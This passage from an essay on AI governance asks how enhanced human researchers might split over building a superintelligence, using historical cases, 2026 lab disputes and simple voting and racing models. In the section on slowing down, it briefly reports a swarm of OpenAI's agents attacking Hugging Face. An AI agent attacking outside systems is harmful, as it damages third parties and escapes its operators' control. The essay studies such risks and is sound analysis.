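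Scientists could also be punished for lawful dissent. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. An institution that punishes people for unwelcome advice will receive less of it, and may encourage people with strong objections to act in secret.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The people who build AI have been divided over it for more than a decade. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears*, 2026). That December, he, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, in part because they did not want Google alone to control the technology. In 2021, a group of OpenAI's staff quit to found Anthropic. Anthropic has presented itself ever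 since as the more responsible and safety-minded company (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

Each group of founders thought the technology was dangerous, did not want to leave it to the people already building it, and then began competing with them. Hall's fear of an American monopoly led him to a similar conclusion, although founding a company, unlike his espionage, is legal and public. Concern about safety was surely not the founders' only motive, and AI might have advanced about as quickly without them. Still, people who shared a fear, and in Anthropic's case had worked together for years, chose to build separately rather than settle their differences.

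### The argument over slowing down

By 2026 many people at these companies wanted help slowing down. On July 28 employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They were therefore asking for much less than the halt Yudkowsky wants.

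The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with his chief scientist. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* quotes Zuckerberg's argument that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

A petition is worse evidence of what a group thinks than Daniels's secret ballot, because it doesn't count the people who declined to sign. Some signers were also cautious. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signers are anonymous.

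On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies, and international cooperation. He cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories, after years of feuds, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

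This is some of the best evidence that rivals can agree on the facts when the danger becomes concrete, as Benson-Tilsen expects smarter people to do. But an alarming incident seems to have prompted the agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not survive its first serious failure with a superintelligence.

The agreement was also shallow. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer that there was no chance of the world ending in 2030 and that the industry needed no new regulations. Zuckerberg said that competition and liability already gave each company enough reason to train its models safely. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes Altman as saying that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'".

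Even the people most worried about losing control of AI disagreed about how to prevent it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, shared Anthropic's concern but objected to its training its chatbot, Claude, on ideas about consciousness and welfare. He thought an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. Augmented researchers would have to resolve factual disagreements like this one about how to design AI.

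Others suspected the companies' motives. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), smaller developers said a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still co-chairs his science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

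They didn't do that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the difficulty in July. AI developers were coming to agree that they might soon need to slow down, but no company could risk doing so alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR later found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's assessment overlapped in time with Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether he acted on his own advice afterwards.

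On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued. Amodei also asked for laws that would let the government block dangerous models. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Many ordinary people could have the same worry about augmented researchers.

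Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws.

Commercial pressure explains part of this. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before announcing its delay, while an institute of augmented researchers would presumably have no shareholders. But the institute would still have to answer Zuckerberg's objection to a few institutions controlling superintelligence, because the plan would concentrate that control even more.

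### How often do such splits happen?

We can't tell from these cases how often scientists on dangerous projects disagree, because the cases are famous largely for their disagreements. A historian who wanted to estimate the rate would have to list dangerous technologies without first checking how the scientists behaved, then count how many groups split. The list would include some cases where scientists cooperated. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their colleagues largely respected it until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year.

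The historian would also have to decide what counts as a split. If it means a public quarrel, the dispute over the hydrogen bomb counts but Hall's spying doesn't, because his colleagues at Los Alamos didn't know about it. American investigators identified him as a suspect around 1950 but never charged him. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, so any count made before then would have left him out.

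## Models: what happens if augmented researchers split

Simple models help show how much harm a split among augmented researchers could do, because they show which disagreements are dangerous and why. Even a fair count of past splits would not show the size of that harm. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the models, so the figures in this section are illustrations unless they come from a named source. The researchers might split over whether a design is safe, what a superintelligence should aim at, or whether to obey the halt.

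### A split over whether a design is safe

Suppose 20 groups of augmented researchers can each switch on a superintelligence, and each will do so only after concluding that the design is safe. The design has a fatal flaw, which each group has only a 5% chance of missing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 notice the flaw is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one group approves the design and kills everyone.

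Better researchers help less than one might hope. If each group misses the flaw only 1% of the time, there is still an 18% chance that at least one group misses it and gives approval. To reduce that chance to 1%, each group could miss such a flaw only about once in 2,000 times.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which may be negative, and each of N people estimates V with some random error. Each person goes ahead if her own estimate is positive. The probability that a given person goes ahead with a harmful initiative is 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed with an SD of 1 and the true value is −1, one person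 acting alone goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

Everyone in this model wants what is best for everybody, and nobody is biased towards acting, but the most optimistic person decides. As a group grows, its highest estimate gets further from the truth, even though the average of its members' estimates tends to get closer. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often whoever most overestimated the goods' value.

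In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, which had almost no wild ones. He expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person to introduce the rabbits, which ruined large areas of farmland. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos, is a less clear-cut case. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Theodore Hall's spying is another example of one person acting where others had not.

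*It Only Takes One*, a working paper on the psychology of such decisions, is slightly more encouraging. It reports that people act alone too often, but also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance makes them more careful when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. Augmented researchers would be in that position, but they might not feel the same reluctance, since people used to being right might worry less about being wrong.

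They might also anticipate the problem and allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out what perfectly rational people would do. Suppose several scientists are deciding separately whether to publish a paper that could be either useful or harmful, and one of them thinks it is useful. Her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others have presumably all judged the paper harmful. Her judgement is no better than theirs, so she should not publish. But the others can reason in the same way and keep quiet whatever they think of the paper. Then she learns nothing from their silence and should trust her own judgement after all.

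The scientists can escape this loop if each one who likes the paper publishes it with a small probability. In the post's example, there are 15 scientists, each right 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a useful one. The best probability is then about 15%. The post's formulas give a 43% chance that a harmful paper is published, compared with 99% if the scientists all trust their own judgement. But there is also an 18% chance that a useful paper stays unpublished. If half the papers are harmful, the scientists make the wrong choice about 30% of the time, compared with 25% if one of them decided for everyone and less than 2% if they took a majority vote.

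Extra intelligence weakens the curse, but voting weakens it much more, and ordinary people can do it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar for when discussion fails. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a dissenter can keep her opinion as long as she doesn't act on it. They prefer that people share their evidence first, but they point out that the information may itself be dangerous, and a working design for a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

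### Choosing a voting rule

An institution could require 15 of the 20 groups to approve a design before anyone switches it on. This would define the earlier promise not to go ahead while a substantial group objects. If each group has an independent 5% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least 15 miss it is far below one in a trillion. The rule would also rarely block a sound design. If each group has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting one, the six or more rejections needed to block it would occur only about once in 3,000 times.

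The low risk depends on the groups making independent errors. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that all the groups share a blind spot that hides the flaw, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same teachers. The risk is then 3% under the 15-group rule, and it would still be 3% with 2,000 groups. Bostrom and colleagues say the same of majority votes, which correct people's biases only when those biases are at least partly independent.

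The institution could do better by splitting the groups into two panels of ten that had trained separately and perhaps used different methods of enhancement. If each panel independently had a 3% chance of a blind spot, the chance that both had one would be 0.09%. Requiring eight approvals from each panel would block a sound design about 2% of the time, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. In practice, the panels' blind spots would overlap somewhat, because everyone would have read much of the same science.

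Requiring unanimity may be safer still, but it can also block sound designs. With the same 5% rate of false rejections, at least one of 20 groups would block a sound design 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Their examples include vetoes at the United Nations Security Council and a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses.

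Blocking a sound design is risky even if the researchers can try again, because the halt may collapse in the meantime. Suppose they can resubmit the design once a year, with a fresh 36% chance of unanimous approval, and the halt has the same 5% yearly chance of collapse as before. The chance that the halt collapses before they get approval is then about 8%. Requiring unanimity would also not protect against a blind spot that everyone shared. On these numbers, the unanimity rule is worse than the 15-group rule.

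The institution would also have to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to groups able to build a superintelligence could skew the result, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may have stopped developing the means to carry it out. If 40 groups began work on a type of design and the 20 most worried ones gave up, a vote among the remaining 20 would leave out most of the objectors. A group might also want a vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result. The others would have good reason to exclude it, although that wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

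There is a reasonable case against this caution. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't obviously support them, because a good deal of progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, uses this concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped.

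Both sides of that debate weigh average outcomes. A society can come out ahead if nine unilateral acts do some good and a tenth does some harm, but not if the tenth kills everybody. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a failed attempt at superintelligence would do that should want a strict voting rule, even if mavericks have usually been right.

### A split over the goal

Now suppose the researchers know how to align a superintelligence but form two factions that want it to do different things. Each faction values its own preferred outcome at 1, the other's at 0.1, a compromise at 0.7 and human extinction at 0. If they don't compromise, they race to finish first. The stronger faction has an 80% chance of winning.

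For the stronger faction, racing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82, which is more than the compromise is worth. But a race leaves less time for checking. If it brings a 20% risk of catastrophe, the value of racing falls to 0.8 × 0.82, or about 0.66, and the compromise is the better choice.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing to the stronger faction | Value of racing to the weaker faction | Value of compromise to each |
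|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The weaker faction always prefers to compromise. The stronger one prefers to race unless it believes the risk from racing is above about 15%. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, typical sceptics ended up with an estimate of 0.12% and typical concerned participants with 20%, on opposite sides of that threshold. They were estimating the risk from AI in general, not from a race between alignment researchers, but a gap that large would be enough to determine whether a stronger faction raced or compromised. Factions that could have settled a dispute about values may therefore race because they disagree about how dangerous racing is.

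The factions also have to agree about who is ahead. If they are evenly matched, racing is worth only 0.55 to each, even if it carries no danger, and both should compromise. But if each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will expect 0.82 from racing and will race. Well-calibrated researchers who compared their estimates would presumably notice that they can't both be right, and this is one of the clearer ways enhancement could help.

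More information isn't always better, though. *Racing to the precipice* models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which any team can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other. The example of the two factions suggests one reason why knowing more can increase the risk. If neither faction knows who is ahead, each may put its chances at 50% and accept a compromise. Once both learn that one of them has an 80% chance, the stronger faction has less reason to accept.

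Hatred between factions can make them take risks they would otherwise refuse. Suppose one of two evenly matched factions could skip some tests, which would add a 20% chance of extinction but raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% if extinction is avoided. It values its own victory at 1 and extinction at 0. If it values its rival's victory at 0.1, skipping the tests lowers its expected value from 0.55 to 0.51, so it does the tests. If it hates the rival's goal enough to value that victory at −1, skipping the tests raises its expected value from 0 to 0.16, so it skips them. Choosing researchers who could accept one another's victories may therefore be as useful as choosing kind ones.

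### When the factions can make a deal

If the factions can adjust the terms of the compromise, they might agree on a version worth 0.85 to the stronger faction and 0.5 to the weaker, which both would prefer to a completely safe race. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that agents with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. He recommends encouraging compromise through tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance.

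How much the two sides can gain from a deal depends on what each wants. Forethought gives the example of a large group with ordinary moral views and a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible anywhere in the universe. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If the two factions of researchers could find a deal this good, worth 0.95 to each, the stronger one would accept it even if racing were perfectly safe.

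People with different values can also share the same resources. In an example from Forethought, one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, and they might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

Trade works badly when both sides have what Forethought calls linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. Suppose each faction values the other's share at a tenth of its own, and they divide the universe in proportion to their chances of winning, with 80% for the stronger. The stronger faction then gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82, and the weaker gets 0.28. Both could expect the same from a safe race. Unless they can find some use of resources that both value highly, they gain from a deal only by avoiding the danger of racing, so a stronger faction that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to sign.

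Having similar values doesn't necessarily make it easier to strike a bargain. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Claudia can strike a good bargain with either of them because she wants different things, but Annie and Bob want to use the same things in incompatible ways. This kind of conflict might be more common in a team of alignment researchers than in a random sample of the public, since people who devote their lives to the long-term future probably care about the same parts of it.

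Threats are another obstacle. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover gave up some resources. She would then either lose the resources or risk an outcome she considers terrible. Forethought points out that decent people may be at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats themselves. It doesn't claim to have studied the subject deeply, and there is little public writing on it, partly because drawing attention to threats could encourage them.

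The factions would also need a way to hold each other to the bargain. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would remove the need for trust, but the researchers would need their contract before the superintelligence existed. They could try to write the terms into the first system and have both factions inspect it. This would work only if both could tell whether the system would do what the terms required. That is the alignment problem again, and each side would also worry that the other had hidden something.

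A deal that suits the researchers could still be bad for everyone else. Forethought warns that when few people hold power, the bargain is less likely to include the correct moral view. Wider participation has its own risk, which Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* illustrates with drug laws. From a hedonist's point of view, a majority that bans MDMA may be banning one of the best experiences available. If ordinary voters set the terms, they might likewise forbid something that matters enormously to a minority but very little to themselves.

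### A split over the halt

Some augmented people may not want to wait for anyone's approval. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists the objection that the contest between regulators and AI researchers could have a tipping point. Authorities may keep dangerous research under control until the researchers' abilities pass some threshold, and then lose control quickly. He compares this to tax evasion and to film and music piracy.

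Suppose ten secret projects are trying to build a superintelligence during the halt, and inspectors have a 99% chance of catching each one in time. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. If enhancement produces enough capable people for 50 projects, that chance rises to 39%. If the new projects are also better at hiding, so that inspectors catch only 95% of them, it rises to 92%. But if enhanced inspectors catch 99.9%, the chance with 50 projects is only 5%. Small differences in who gains most from enhancement can therefore greatly change the chance that a project gets through.

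Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why the regulators might fall behind. Existing institutions have learned to deal with ordinary people, not augmented ones. Officials might not understand what an augmented researcher was doing, or notice when she was lying or mistaken. The arguments that persuade most people that AI is dangerous might not persuade her. She might also conclude that nobody sensible was in charge and that the world needed shaking up. Teachers and parents might find it harder to pass on their values to an augmented child who needed support they didn't know how to give.

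The people running the halt would benefit less directly. Most of the officials and voters who have to support it are already adults, so a method that works on embryos would not make them smarter. Enhancement could also start quarrels within and between countries over who should have access to it, which would distract governments from enforcing the halt.

The enhancement programme could also give outsiders a reason to break the halt it depends on, even before the augmented researchers have done anything. AI companies might hurry to finish before cleverer people could replace or stop them. A government that saw a rival enhancing its citizens and refusing to share the method might turn to AI to avoid falling behind.

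### Whether alignment would gain ground

Benson-Tilsen thinks capabilities research might benefit more than alignment even if enhanced people divided themselves evenly between the two. Capabilities researchers have plenty of experiments to run and partly working systems to improve. They can combine a new training method with many existing designs, so one idea leads to others, and many people can work at once without getting in each other's way.

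Alignment researchers have less to work with, because many of the field's hardest problems will appear only in systems that don't exist yet. They often make progress by learning why an approach can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this with P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of arguments can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know these results will probably waste her time on an argument already ruled out. Each researcher therefore has to absorb most of what others have learned before she can contribute, which limits how much a field gains from having more people.

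He adds that speeding up both fields equally wouldn't be enough if alignment is behind. Suppose that at today's pace it would take 40 years to solve alignment and 20 years to build an unaligned superintelligence. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they take 20 and 10 years, so the unaligned superintelligence still comes first, and everyone dies a decade sooner. For alignment to be solved first, work on it would have to speed up by more than twice as much as work on capabilities. Building an aligned superintelligence also requires knowing how to build a superintelligence, so the alignment researchers would have to make some of the dangerous discoveries themselves.

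A halt that holds changes this calculation, because it stops one side of the race. But if the halt covered only large data centres, exploratory work could continue on ordinary computers.

Benson-Tilsen himself thinks that enhancement would reduce the danger overall. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he uses Bostrom's reversal test. He thinks that making people less intelligent plainly wouldn't lower the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if people were already at exactly the safest level, so making them more intelligent would probably lower the risk. He doesn't call this a real proof, and his own list of objections includes the decent answer that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could do harm. If that answer is right, the reversal test supports gradual gains across a whole population better than it supports a leap by a few people.

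He also expects a smarter world to be richer and healthier, which would weaken the temptation to gamble on AI and leave more resources for watching those who did. He suspects that some gifted children are drawn to AI because they grow up without peers and look for an ambitious project they can pursue alone. With enough clever friends, they might prefer to do science together. He calls this quite speculative, and it could go the other way, since gifted friends would also make it easier for a gifted child to start an AI project.

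His most general reply is that each objection points to another problem that needs brainpower. If society steers its cleverest people into dangerous research, someone has to work out how to stop that, and smarter people would be better at that too. This is fair in the long run, but the people who could repair the institutions would grow up alongside the people who could evade them, and evading an institution usually takes less time than repairing it.

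His argument that widely shared enhancement would strengthen the majority against dangerous minorities is the best answer to regulatory escape. In the example of the 50 secret projects, it depends on inspectors improving at least as fast as the people they inspect. The inspectors would have greater numbers and legal authority, but even a 99% success rate would not be enough.

### When nobody disagrees

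Making the researchers as united as possible could also cause problems. Benson-Tilsen warns that a like-minded community might fail to catch its own mistakes. A large early group of enhanced people might also drift into AI research together instead of spreading across many professions. The public might trust them too much, and they might persuade the public to let them build a superintelligence.

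The prestige that "Proof by Intimidation" relies on could therefore support a wrong conclusion. If a group of brilliant people were nearly unanimous but wrong, they could be very persuasive when they asked governments to lift the halt.

An outsider could easily overrate the groups' agreement. Suppose half of all proposed designs are fatally flawed, and the earlier figures for independent mistakes and shared blind spots hold. If an outsider hears that one group has approved a design, she should put the chance of a fatal flaw at about 8%. If she hears that at least 15 of the 20 groups approve, she should lower that to about 3%, and hearing from thousands more groups with the same blind spot should barely change her estimate. If she thought the groups were independent, their approvals would make her practically certain that the design was safe.

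A few persistent critics would be worth keeping even if they were usually wrong. The institution could pay some researchers only to find flaws and bring in people who had learned the subject elsewhere. It would have to do this deliberately, because a team that chooses its own recruits will probably choose people who agree with it.

### Testing the three safeguards

The If Anyone Builds It supplement proposes altruistic people, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution as safeguards. These address power grabs and bad incentives, but they cover honest disagreement less fully.

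Choosing altruists does not remove the unilateralist's curse, which arises even among people who all want the common good. It could make the curse worse, since an altruist who is sure that a design would end disease may feel she has no right to wait. In a dispute about goals, altruists should be less likely to make threats or to prefer extinction to a rival's victory. But Forethought thinks that people who want to shape the whole universe are unusually common among the altruistically minded today, and these people often have linear values, which make trade hardest. Choosing altruists would also screen out people who might break the halt for money or fame, but not someone like Hall.

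Slow enhancement gives regulators and colleagues time to adjust. If each cohort is only a little smarter than the one before, the older researchers can still follow most of the younger ones' reasoning and may catch some of their mistakes. Small gaps between cohorts also make it harder for a more capable group to suddenly escape everyone else's control.

Slow enhancement has a less obvious drawback in a dispute about goals. Consider a faction that has an 80% chance of winning a race today but expects only a 20% chance once the next, cleverer cohort grows up. If it races now, its expected payoff is 0.82. If it waits, its expected payoff from racing will fall to 0.28, and it will have to bargain from that weaker position. Von Neumann's case for preventive war rested on a similar fear of a rival growing stronger. Slow enhancement would recreate this situation with every generation, unless the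 factions had already made an agreement that later cohorts would honour.

A well-designed institution does the most to manage a split. It could set the voting rule, keep two separately trained panels, and pay for criticism. It could fix the terms of a compromise before anyone knew which faction would be stronger. It could also borrow CEV's fail-safe, so that the machine would stay off if the researchers deadlocked.

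Some of this wouldn't require anyone to be as intelligent as the researchers. A guard who controls a data centre's power supply can check whether 15 groups have approved a design without understanding it. But she would have to refuse when someone much cleverer argued for an exception, and she could guard only the computers she knew about.
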